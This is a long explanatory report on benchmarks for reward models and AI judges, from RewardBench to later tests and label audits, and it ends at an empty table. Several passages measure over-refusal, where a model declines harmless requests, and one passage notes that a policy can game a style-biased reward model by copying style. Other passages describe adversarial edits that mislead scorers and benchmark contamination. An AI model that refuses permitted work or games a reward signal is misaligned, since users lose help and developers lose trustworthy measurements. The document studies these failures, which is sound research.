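In early 2024, comparing GPT-4 with open reward models required combining papers that used different test sets and sometimes reported conflicting results for the same model. On 20 March 2024, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 new preference pairs with a public leaderboard. The launch announcement, Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), covered more than 30 models. A later version of the paper by Lambert and colleagues covered more than 80 and added GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May.

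### Why Ai2 built a new test

Most developers were testing reward models on held-out parts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's early datasets, where labellers often disagree. Newer training datasets, such as UltraFeedback, had no test split, so developers who trained on them still tested on the older ones.

Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling of the older preference test sets at 60% to 70%. That estimate is too low for most of the sets, but the underlying complaint is fair, because a reward model that gets a quarter of the pairs wrong may have misjudged the answers or just disagreed with one labeller's taste.

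RewardBench was meant to remove that doubt. In most of its new pairs, one answer is worse for a reason a reader can check, such as a bug or a factual error, so a good reward model should get every pair right.

### What the five sections contain

| Section | Pairs | Sources | Why the chosen answer counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | A stronger model wrote it, or GPT-4 rated it much higher |
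| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench, LLMBar | GPT-4 rated it somewhat higher, or only it follows the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Ai2's refusal prompts, XSTest, Do-Not-Answer | It declines a harmful request or answers a harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack, PRM800K | It is working code or a reference solution |
| Prior Sets | 17,154 | Anthropic's data, SHP, OpenAI's summaries | Labellers or Reddit voters preferred it |

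The first four sections are new and hold 2,985 pairs.

In the easiest Chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected one. Another 95 pairs compare Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B, because the two models' answers have almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters) but very different quality. The MT-Bench pairs use GPT-4's ratings on a ten-point scale. The Chat section pairs answers rated 10 with answers rated 1, and answers rated 9 with answers rated 2 to 5. Chat Hard pairs answers rated 7 or 8 with answers rated 5 or 6.

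Ai2's researchers read the pairs and discarded about 10% of the MT-Bench answers, but some bad pairs remained. In one that the paper prints as an example, the prompt is to count how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph. "Amazon" appears seven times, but the chosen answer counts it twice and the rejected answer counts it once. GPT-4 had given the chosen answer a 9.

Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark designed to fool general-purpose judges. In its adversarial pairs, the rejected answer looks good but responds to a different instruction. For example, suppose a prompt asks for three breakfast recipes without eggs. The chosen answer gives three in plain sentences, while the rejected answer is a polished, detailed list of three egg recipes, written for a similar prompt that asked for them. A scorer that rewards polish will get the pair wrong.

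These pairs worked as intended. GPT-3.5 was right on only 14.9% of the 134 pairs built from neighbouring prompts, and Open Assistant, one of Meta's two baselines, on only 5.2%. GPT-4o and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo were close to chance, at 50.7% and 53.0%.

The Safety section tests for two faults, preferring harmful answers and preferring unnecessary refusals. In 490 pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal or some other harmless reply to a request that a model should not fulfil. In the other 250, the request only sounds dangerous, as when a novelist asks how to describe an assassination, and the rejected answer is a refusal. A scorer that always preferred the more cautious answer would get about 66% of the section right. Separate scores for each subset show which fault a scorer has. One of the Beaver models, trained to detect harm, preferred the refusal on 99% of the dangerous requests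 but preferred the answer that wasn't a refusal on only 35% of the harmless ones.

For code, HumanEvalPack supplies 164 problems in each of six programming languages, with a working solution and a buggy one that often differ by only a word or two. One problem asks for a Rust function that returns the second-smallest number in a list. The two solutions differ only in what they return when no such number exists. For an empty list, the chosen code returns −1 and the rejected code returns 0. The prompt asks for "None" in that case, but neither solution returns it, and the function's declared type does not allow it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, considered the pair ill-posed for that reason. It is one of only three Reasoning pairs that they dropped because the models they tested had no clear majority verdict, so most of the code pairs are probably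 sounder.

The mathematics pairs set a reference solution against a wrong solution by a version of GPT-4.

### How the weighting works

The final score is a weighted average of the five section scores:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

The open reward model ArmoRM scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the first four sections and 74.3 on the fifth, Prior Sets. Its weighted average is 89.0. Lambert and colleagues gave Prior Sets half the weight of the other sections because its labels are noisy and its tasks are loosely defined.

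Each pair is supposed to count equally within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety. Reasoning averages one score for mathematics and one for code, because code pairs would otherwise make up 69% of it. Prior Sets averages the scores of its four datasets equally, regardless of size. As a result, one Chat pair affects the final score about 200 times as much as one of the 9,000 summary pairs.

The published Safety scores do not quite follow the stated rule of counting every pair equally. Under that rule, ArmoRM would score 90.5 instead of 92.2, and SteamSHP 37.8 instead of 29.0. Correcting ArmoRM's Safety score would lower its final score by about 0.4 points, and it would still rank first.

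### The ranking in spring 2024

| Scorer | Type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | Reward model | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | Judge | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Judge | 95.3 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 83.9 |
| FsfairX (8B) | Reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
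| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Judge | 96.6 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Starling-34B | Reward model | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 | 81.4 |
| Tülu 2 (70B) | DPO | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
| UltraRM (13B) | Reward model | 96.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| Open Assistant | Reward model | 83.2 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 | 58.4 | 54.3 |
| SteamSHP-XL | Reward model | 85.5 | 36.8 | 29.0 | 38.4 | 65.0 | 49.4 |

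Starling-34B led RewardBench at its launch, when three of the top five were DPO models. Two months later, ArmoRM scored more than seven points higher than Starling-34B.

The DPO models did surprisingly poorly on Prior Sets. Tülu 2 did respectably on the four new sections but scored 52.8% on Prior Sets, barely above guessing, and its two smaller versions scored 49.5% and 47.7%. Training data cannot fully explain these low scores, because the Starling models had not trained on the Prior Sets datasets either and scored around 70%.

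DPO models do not fail on all human labels. Lambert and colleagues also ran the scorers on human votes from MT-Bench, which do not count towards the ranking, and Tülu 2 agreed with 63.9% of them. Unlike SHP's Reddit comments and OpenAI's summaries, MT-Bench's chatbot answers resemble the text that DPO models learn from. The implicit reward may be less accurate on text that the model would not write itself, although nobody tested this directly.

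DPO models are also easy to run incorrectly, because scoring them requires the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues left the reference model out, the average scores of 14 DPO models fell by 4.5 to 18 points. With a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy dropped to about chance. Some developers do not document which reference model they used, so some of the low DPO scores may be artefacts.

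### Did trained models overtake GPT-4?

The best reward models on RewardBench scored higher than GPT-4. GPT-4 had beaten both open baselines in Meta's 2023 test, and it still beat them on every section of RewardBench, by about 30 points overall. Reward models overtook it because developers had trained much better ones since Meta's test.

ArmoRM led the January version of GPT-4 by 4.7 points. About half of that lead came from Reasoning and another quarter from Safety. On Chat Hard, ArmoRM was ahead of GPT-4 Turbo by 1.4 points, or about six pairs, and every other trained reward model was well behind both. GPT-4 was therefore still relatively strong on adversarial instructions in spring 2024.

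The Reasoning lead needs a closer look, because it comes entirely from mathematics:

| Scorer | Mathematics | Code (average of six languages) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98.7 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 76.3 | 97.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 67.3 | 98.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.1 | 96.3 |
| A 1.4B Open Assistant model | 95.1 | 60.0 |
| Beaver-7B | 8.7 | 60.5 |

GPT-4 was slightly ahead on code, but on mathematics it scored 19 points below a 1.4-billion-parameter model that could barely tell working code from buggy code. The small model surely didn't get its mathematics score by checking the solutions. In every mathematics pair, the chosen answer is a reference solution and the rejected one is machine-written, so the two probably differ in style, and a scorer can do very well by favoring the style of the references. Beaver-7B's score of 8.7% would then reflect the opposite preference.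 Lambert and colleagues warn that formats in the reasoning section may contain spurious clues.

It is unknown how much ArmoRM relied on the same clue. If it had scored 76.3 on mathematics, the same as GPT-4, its overall lead would have been 2.2 points instead of 4.7.

During the rest of 2024, trained models widened their lead. Their developers usually reported the average of the four new sections, without Prior Sets, so the table uses that average for every scorer.

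| Scorer | Released | Average of the four new sections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 84.7 |
| ArmoRM | May 2024 | 90.8 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | June 2024 | 92.0 |
| Google's FLAMe-RM-24B | July 2024 | 87.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | September 2024 | 93.8 |
| An NVIDIA reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B | October 2024 | 94.1 |

Unlike the other trained models in this table, FLAMe writes a verdict as a judge does, but Google trained it on a large collection of human judgments. It also beat GPT-4, so the trained models' advantage did not depend on outputting a score.

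General-purpose judges were not all alike. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 88.1 on the new sections, ahead of every GPT-4 version and of FLAMe, and its 80.6% on Chat Hard was the best in the spring ranking. (The paper lists a second row under the same name with an overall score of 80.7, which may belong to a different Gemini model.)

The way Ai2 built the test somewhat favored GPT-4. Ai2 used GPT-4's own ratings to label the 105 MT-Bench pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in another 100. This makes the higher scores of the best trained reward models somewhat more convincing, at least outside mathematics.

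### Small subsets and scores near the maximum

Many of RewardBench's subsets are too small to distinguish reward models with similar accuracy. One MT-Bench subset has 37 pairs, so a single pair changes a model's accuracy by 2.7 points. ArmoRM's accuracy on that subset is 86.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 98%. Even on a subset of 100 pairs, an accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

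The overall score is more precise. Combining the sections with their weights gives ArmoRM and GPT-4 standard errors of roughly 0.6 points each, so the 4.7-point gap between them is not due to chance. But three GPT-4 versions and FsfairX all score between 83.3 and 84.3, which is so close that their order means little. The true uncertainty is slightly larger than these standard errors because the six versions of each coding problem are not independent.

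RewardBench's Chat category left almost no room for improvement from the start. FsfairX was right on all but two of its 358 pairs (99.4%), and most of the leading models scored above 95%. By October 2024, the top two models were 0.3 points apart overall, well within the margin of error. Malik and colleagues responded in 2025 with RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

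Ai2 tried to remove the best-known clue, length, by keeping the chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, but other regularities remained. Open Assistant ranked the working solution first on all 164 Python problems but on only one of the 164 C++ problems. The problems are the same in both languages, so judgments about the code are very unlikely to explain the gap. It could come from a formatting difference that favored the working solution in Python and the faulty one in C++, or from a fault in how the model was run.

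### RewardBench prompts in Skywork's training data

In September 2024 the Chinese company Skywork released a training set of about 80,000 preference pairs along with the reward models that then led the leaderboard. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, found that some of the data overlapped with RewardBench and described this in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. On 9 October 2024 Saumya Malik, who later led the work on RewardBench 2, posted a list of 673 overlapping entries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A second list has 65 entries from HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's preference dataset.

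The overlap seems to have been accidental. It came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset of prompts that Llama 3.1 405B had generated. In the Magpie method, researchers give a language model an empty chat template, and the model fills in a plausible user question. Lambert had not expected data made this way to contain benchmark prompts. The blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* quotes his tentative explanation that Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the prompts and that the model had then reproduced them.

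Skywork removed 4,957 pairs (about 6%) whose wording overlapped heavily with RewardBench prompts and published the remaining 77,016 as version 0.2. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), scores in most categories then rose slightly further.

That result suggests the overlap had not inflated Skywork's scores much. The overlap was in the prompts, and seeing a prompt in training helps less than seeing the same two answers with the same label. But a search for shared runs of words finds only close copies, so paraphrased prompts could have stayed in the cleaned set. The episode also shows that benchmark material can reach a reward model through another company's language model, even if the reward model's developers never handle the benchmark.

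### An audit of the labels in 2026

A scorer can do well on a benchmark for the wrong reasons if some of the labels are wrong. In May 2026, Land and Bikel, researchers at the AI company Writer, searched for mislabeled items in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench contain preference comparisons, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

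Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The test-takers were 114 models from 2023 to 2026, six of them trained reward models. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the probability that a model agrees with an item's label is

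$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. The floor c is the rate at which very weak models match the label, which is about one half for a pair. The ceiling d is the rate for an arbitrarily strong model, and it should be close to 1 if the label is right.

For a pair with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, a ceiling of 1 means that a weak model (θ = −1) agrees with the label 56% of the time and a strong one (θ = 1) 94% of the time. With a ceiling of 0, the weak model agrees 44% of the time and the strong one 6%. A label is therefore suspect if better models agree with it less often.

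Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items on which stronger models did better, so that bad labels would not distort the scale. They then fitted every item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the items whose responses were better explained by d = 0. This flagged 874 of the 19,164 items in the analysis, which excluded items on which the models gave no clear majority answer or all gave the same one.

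GPT-5.4 checked the flags by reading strong models' arguments for and against each label. It classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, not counting subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

These percentages depend on a language model's judgments, and strong models may make the same mistakes. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed which items looked suspicious, but all the models could still share a bias. The method can also mistake a hard question for a bad label. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test whose answers experts had checked, apparently because strong models chose a plausible wrong option that weak models picked only by chance. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to reverse its label.

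RewardBench's flags are concentrated in the two chat sections:

| Section | Pairs in the audit | Flagged | Share of analysed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 280 | 26 | 13% |
| Chat Hard | 443 | 41 | 10% |
| Safety | 583 | 15 | 4% |
| Reasoning | 1,346 | 4 | under 1% |

The pattern is consistent with where the labels come from. Most Reasoning labels are based on tests or reference solutions, while many chat labels depend on GPT-4's old ratings or on which model wrote the answer. In one flagged pair from MT-Bench, the user asks about business etiquette in Japan. The chosen answer states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected one gives sensible advice about hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

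Wrong labels also provide a test for contamination. A scorer that judges answers on their merits should usually disagree with them, whereas one that has learned the benchmark's labels or quirks will agree. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the labels on flagged items 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It did not stand out on the multiple-choice tests.

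This model belongs to a later series than the one with the known overlap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes the series' strong benchmark results to SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs, and takes the results as evidence that the data cover a wide range of preferences. Land and Bikel suggest that the results may also reflect benchmark items in the data, or repeated tuning against public benchmarks that taught the model their peculiarities. Skywork did not release the training data for this series, so outsiders cannot check for overlap. A third possibility is that the model shares a preference, such as for a certain format, with the people or programs that made the labels.

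This could noticeably affect a ranking. If the gap between 78% and 38% held for the flagged pairs in every section of RewardBench, it would make a difference of about 2 points in the average of the four new sections, as much as separated first place from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in October 2024.

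## Late 2024: test pairs that separate correctness from style

Many of RewardBench's chat pairs match an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. The strong model's answer is usually better, but it also differs in wording and layout. A reward model can therefore rank such a pair correctly from style alone, regardless of whether either answer is true. A policy trained with that reward model can then raise its score by copying the style.

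Two benchmarks from October 2024, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, separate correctness from style by taking both answers from the same model and making sure one is wrong. A third from the same month, RMB, covers a wider range of real prompts but still favours pairs from different models.

### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, used GPT-4o to write nearly all the answers. The wrong answer comes about differently in each domain:

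| Domain | Prompts | Source of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o inserts a factual error into the correct answer |
| Mathematics | 529 | A failed attempt by GPT-4o |
| Code | 228 | A failed attempt by GPT-4o |
| Safety, harmless requests | 157 | GPT-4o refuses, under an over-cautious instruction |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B complies |

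Unit tests and reference answers determine which attempt is right in code and mathematics, and people checked the chat answers. In the last row the two answers do come from different models, so a reward model can still use the old shortcut on about a fifth of the prompts.

The errors are small. In one chat pair, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one changes "superposition" to "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. In a code pair, the task is to round numbers such as 14.5 away from zero. The rejected solution calls Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds 14.5 to 14.

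GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for being correct, 1.0 for detail and another 0.3 for Markdown. If the short wrong answer scores 1.0, the nine margins (chosen score minus rejected score) are:

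| | Rejected, short (1.0) | Rejected, detailed (2.0) | Rejected, Markdown (2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen, short (1.5)** | +0.5 (normal) | −0.5 (hard) | −0.8 (hard) |
| **Chosen, detailed (2.5)** | +1.5 (easy) | +0.5 (normal) | +0.2 (hard) |
| **Chosen, Markdown (2.8)** | +1.8 (easy) | +0.8 (easy) | +0.5 (normal) |

Normal accuracy comes from the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy comes from the cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy from the cells above it, where the wrong answer does. This invented model gets 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 33% on hard ones. It always scores the wrong answer lower when the styles match, but in most hard comparisons the wrong answer's extra detail raises its score by more than the error lowers it.

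### Scores when style favours the wrong answer

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 68.3 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (DPO) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
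| Tülu 2.5 (13B), trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

Liu and colleagues stress that the hard accuracy of the leading model, Skywork, is 46.6%, which is worse than random guessing. A model can still detect errors with a hard accuracy that low. If it scored answers only by style, it would get each pair of styles right in one direction and wrong in the other, so its easy and hard accuracies would add up to 100%. Skywork's add up to 135.6%. The Tülu model comes much closer to scoring by style alone, with a sum of 102.5%. SOLAR mildly favors plainer answers, which raises its accuracy on the hard comparisons and lowers it on the easy ones.

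Safety scores raise the averages considerably. Skywork scored 95.7% on safety, against 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code. Models of the time could do better on the hard mathematics pairs, since InternLM2-7B-Reward got 67.0% of them right.

DPO models did better here than on the older human-preference sets of RewardBench. Liu and colleagues compared DPO models and standard reward models from the Tülu 2.5 family, trained on the same four datasets. For each dataset, the DPO model scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher than the standard model, but without the reference model it scored lower on all four comparisons.

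The 2024 paper tested only trained models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* later reported results on the same test for two general-purpose models used as judges. GPT-4o scored 73.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.5%, close to the 75.4% of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best of the earlier open reward models in its comparison.

RM-Bench controls only for length and Markdown. One Tülu reward model strongly preferred answers that contained code without an explanation, a preference that the grid doesn't isolate. Length is also imperfectly matched within a style. The detailed chat answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, so a bias toward longer answers can lower a model's score even on "normal" chat comparisons.

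### JudgeBench: a model's own right and wrong answers

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started from hard questions with known answers: university-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each test pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. They reasoned that a model that can't reliably solve a problem will probably struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

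An automatic checker can mark a correct solution as wrong because of its format, which would give judges a clue unrelated to correctness. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini check each answer again and dropped those on which it disagreed with the checker, which left 350 pairs.

Every judge evaluates each pair in both orders. It gets the point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie in the other order. Contradictory verdicts count as errors.

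| Scorer | Kind | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General-purpose judge | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General-purpose judge | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning model as judge | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model as judge | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
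| o3-mini (high effort) | Reasoning model as judge | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Reward model | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |

(A later version of the paper added DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which came out in January 2025.)

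Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored far higher than the others. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 70.6% to 80.9%. The reward models in the table got exactly half of the 42 coding pairs right, which is what guessing would give.

The scoring rule makes the comparison between GPT-4o and the reward models less clear. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the level of random guessing, but a judge that guesses independently in each order gets only 25% under their rule. GPT-4o gets no credit for a pair if its verdict changes with the order of the responses, which can't happen with a reward model. If those pairs earned half a point, GPT-4o would score between 56.6% and 78.3%, depending on how many of its errors were of that kind. The reward models' 62% to 64% falls inside that range.

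Comparing two judges with the same base model and scoring rule gives a fairer measure of what training adds. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 40.9%, and a Skywork judge trained from Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4%.

GPT-4o is also at a disadvantage because it wrote the answers in the pairs. When Tan and colleagues built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o overtook it with 53.9%. The ranking of judges on JudgeBench can therefore depend on which model wrote the answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists both sets as parts of the benchmark, so readers need to know which set a published score covers.

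Judging the pairs was about as hard as solving the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The gap varied by subject, with GPT-4o scoring 16 points higher at judging mathematics than at solving it, but 14 points lower at judging code than at writing it.

### RMB: labels from GPT-4's ratings

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *RMB* to cover more of what people ask chatbots. They took most of its more than 3,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, sorted the prompts into 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harmful request, and collected answers from 14 language models. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good answer should have, then rated every answer on a five-point scale. The researchers paired answers with different ratings and excluded pairs with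 a gap of 2.5 points or more, which left more than 18,000 pairs.

A second part of the test gives the scorer one better answer and a list of worse ones. The scorer earns the point only if it ranks the better answer above all the worse ones.

| Scorer | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 73.8 |
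| Starling-34B | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 | 70.6 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 78.7 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 49.7 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 65.3 | 47.2 | 72.1 | 56.1 | 60.2 |

GPT-4o scored highest overall, but its 81.5% measures agreement with labels from GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model. To check the labels, Zhou and colleagues had three human annotators compare a sample of 200 pairs. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

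These figures only loosely bound how often GPT-4o agrees with people. On helpfulness, GPT-4o disagrees with the label on 18.5% of pairs, and people disagree with it on 24.6%. GPT-4o and people could therefore agree with each other on anywhere from 56.9% of pairs, if their disagreements with the label never overlap, to 93.9%, if people also disagree with the label on every pair where GPT-4o does.

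Claude, which comes from a different company, beat GPT-4o on helpfulness, so family resemblance doesn't fully explain the judges' success. Claude did much worse on the harmlessness lists. Zhou and colleagues report that safety policies sometimes make general-purpose models give a neutral reply instead of comparing answers to a harmful request, which lowers their score even if they can tell the answers apart.

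### What each kind of label can show

| Source of the label | Examples | What high accuracy shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human vote | Anthropic's and Meta's test sets, SHP | The scorer predicts what such people choose | People disagree, and they overlook errors that they can't check |
| Checkable fact | JudgeBench; RM-Bench's mathematics and code | The scorer can tell right answers from wrong ones | Only questions with a verifiable answer qualify |
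| Model rating | RMB; part of RewardBench | The scorer agrees with the model that gave the ratings | The rating model's mistakes become the standard |

Favoring long or well-formatted answers can raise a scorer's accuracy on human votes, but it can also lead the scorer to pick the wrong answer on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is incorrect regardless of style. A scorer can therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

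Labelling pairs by checkable facts removes the limit that labellers' disagreement puts on accuracy, but it leaves out tone, clarity and judgment about what the user needs, which are a large part of what developers train reward models to recognise. Also, usually only the final result is checked, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct.

Model ratings are cheap enough to cover thousands of ordinary requests that have no checkable answer. But they poorly measure models that judge better than the rater, because RMB counts an error whenever a newer model rightly disagrees with GPT-4 Turbo.

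GPT-4o's accuracy varies widely across the three benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that it scores 67.7% on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, which also contains pairs with checkable answers, and 59.8% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o's accuracy on RMB was about 81%. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the labels can't account for the whole gap.

### Rewording the same pairs

Another way to test whether a scorer relies on style is to reword an existing test and check whether the scorer still makes the same choices. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to RewardBench, none of which should affect which answer is better. Some are mild, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. Others are meant to mislead the scorer. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the working code and "# good" to every line of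 the faulty code.

A difference in formatting may help explain RewardBench's suspiciously high mathematics scores. Every correct solution puts its final result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. This probably explains how a small model that was poor at judging code did so well on the mathematics pairs.

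Wu and colleagues tested seven standard reward models and three that answer in text, all near the top of RewardBench. Both kinds lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. The standard model with the highest original accuracy lost first place among the seven under 18 of the 28 changes, so the changes affected the models' ranking as well as their accuracy. Some of the drops are more excusable than others, because a paraphrase by a language model can alter the meaning, and a misleading comment makes code worse for a human reader too.

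They then trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. The training data included a paraphrase ỹ of each answer y, and the loss penalised any difference between their scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here s is the score from the training data, and α, which they set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The table compares this robust model with one trained in the standard way:

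| RewardBench section | Standard, original pairs | Robust, original pairs | Standard, changed pairs | Robust, changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The robust model is worse in all four sections of RewardBench, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have rejected it. On the changed pairs, however, it is better in three of the four sections. It also selected better answers in best-of-64 sampling, according to a Llama 3 70B judge.

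### Reward Auditor: falls in confidence

A change of wording can lower the predicted probability that the chosen answer is better without reversing the ranking, so accuracy stays the same. Zang, Wei and colleagues measure this drop in *Reward Auditor* (2026, first released in December 2025) by subtracting the probability after the change from the probability before it for each pair. They divide the average drop by its standard deviation to get an effect size. To test whether the drop could be luck, they randomly flip the signs of the individual differences many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

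An audit of 26 scorers on RM-Bench's pairs used ten kinds of change, five to the prompt and five to the answers. In the chat domain, translating the answers into another language significantly lowered the confidence of 22 scorers, and replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20. Adding quotation marks and similar emphasis to the prompt affected only two. Changes to the answers generally did more damage than changes to the prompt.

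High accuracy did not guarantee stability. Confidence fell significantly under six of the ten changes for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most accurate models on RM-Bench, and under none for the older Starling-34B. But a model with low initial confidence has less to lose, so a small drop is not by itself a sign of quality. The same objection applies to the paper's finding that reward models are robust in mathematics and code, because many of them were already close to guessing in those domains.

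Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, once on clean prompts and answers and once on altered ones. The larger a reward model's measured weakness, the worse its altered-data policy did against its clean-data policy, with a rank correlation of −0.881. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out the middle tends to make a correlation look stronger.

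### Scores in 2026

By 2026, scorers had moved far beyond the levels of late 2024. The newer figures below come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which introduces a judging method and tests it with two general-purpose Qwen3.5 models:

| Scorer | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
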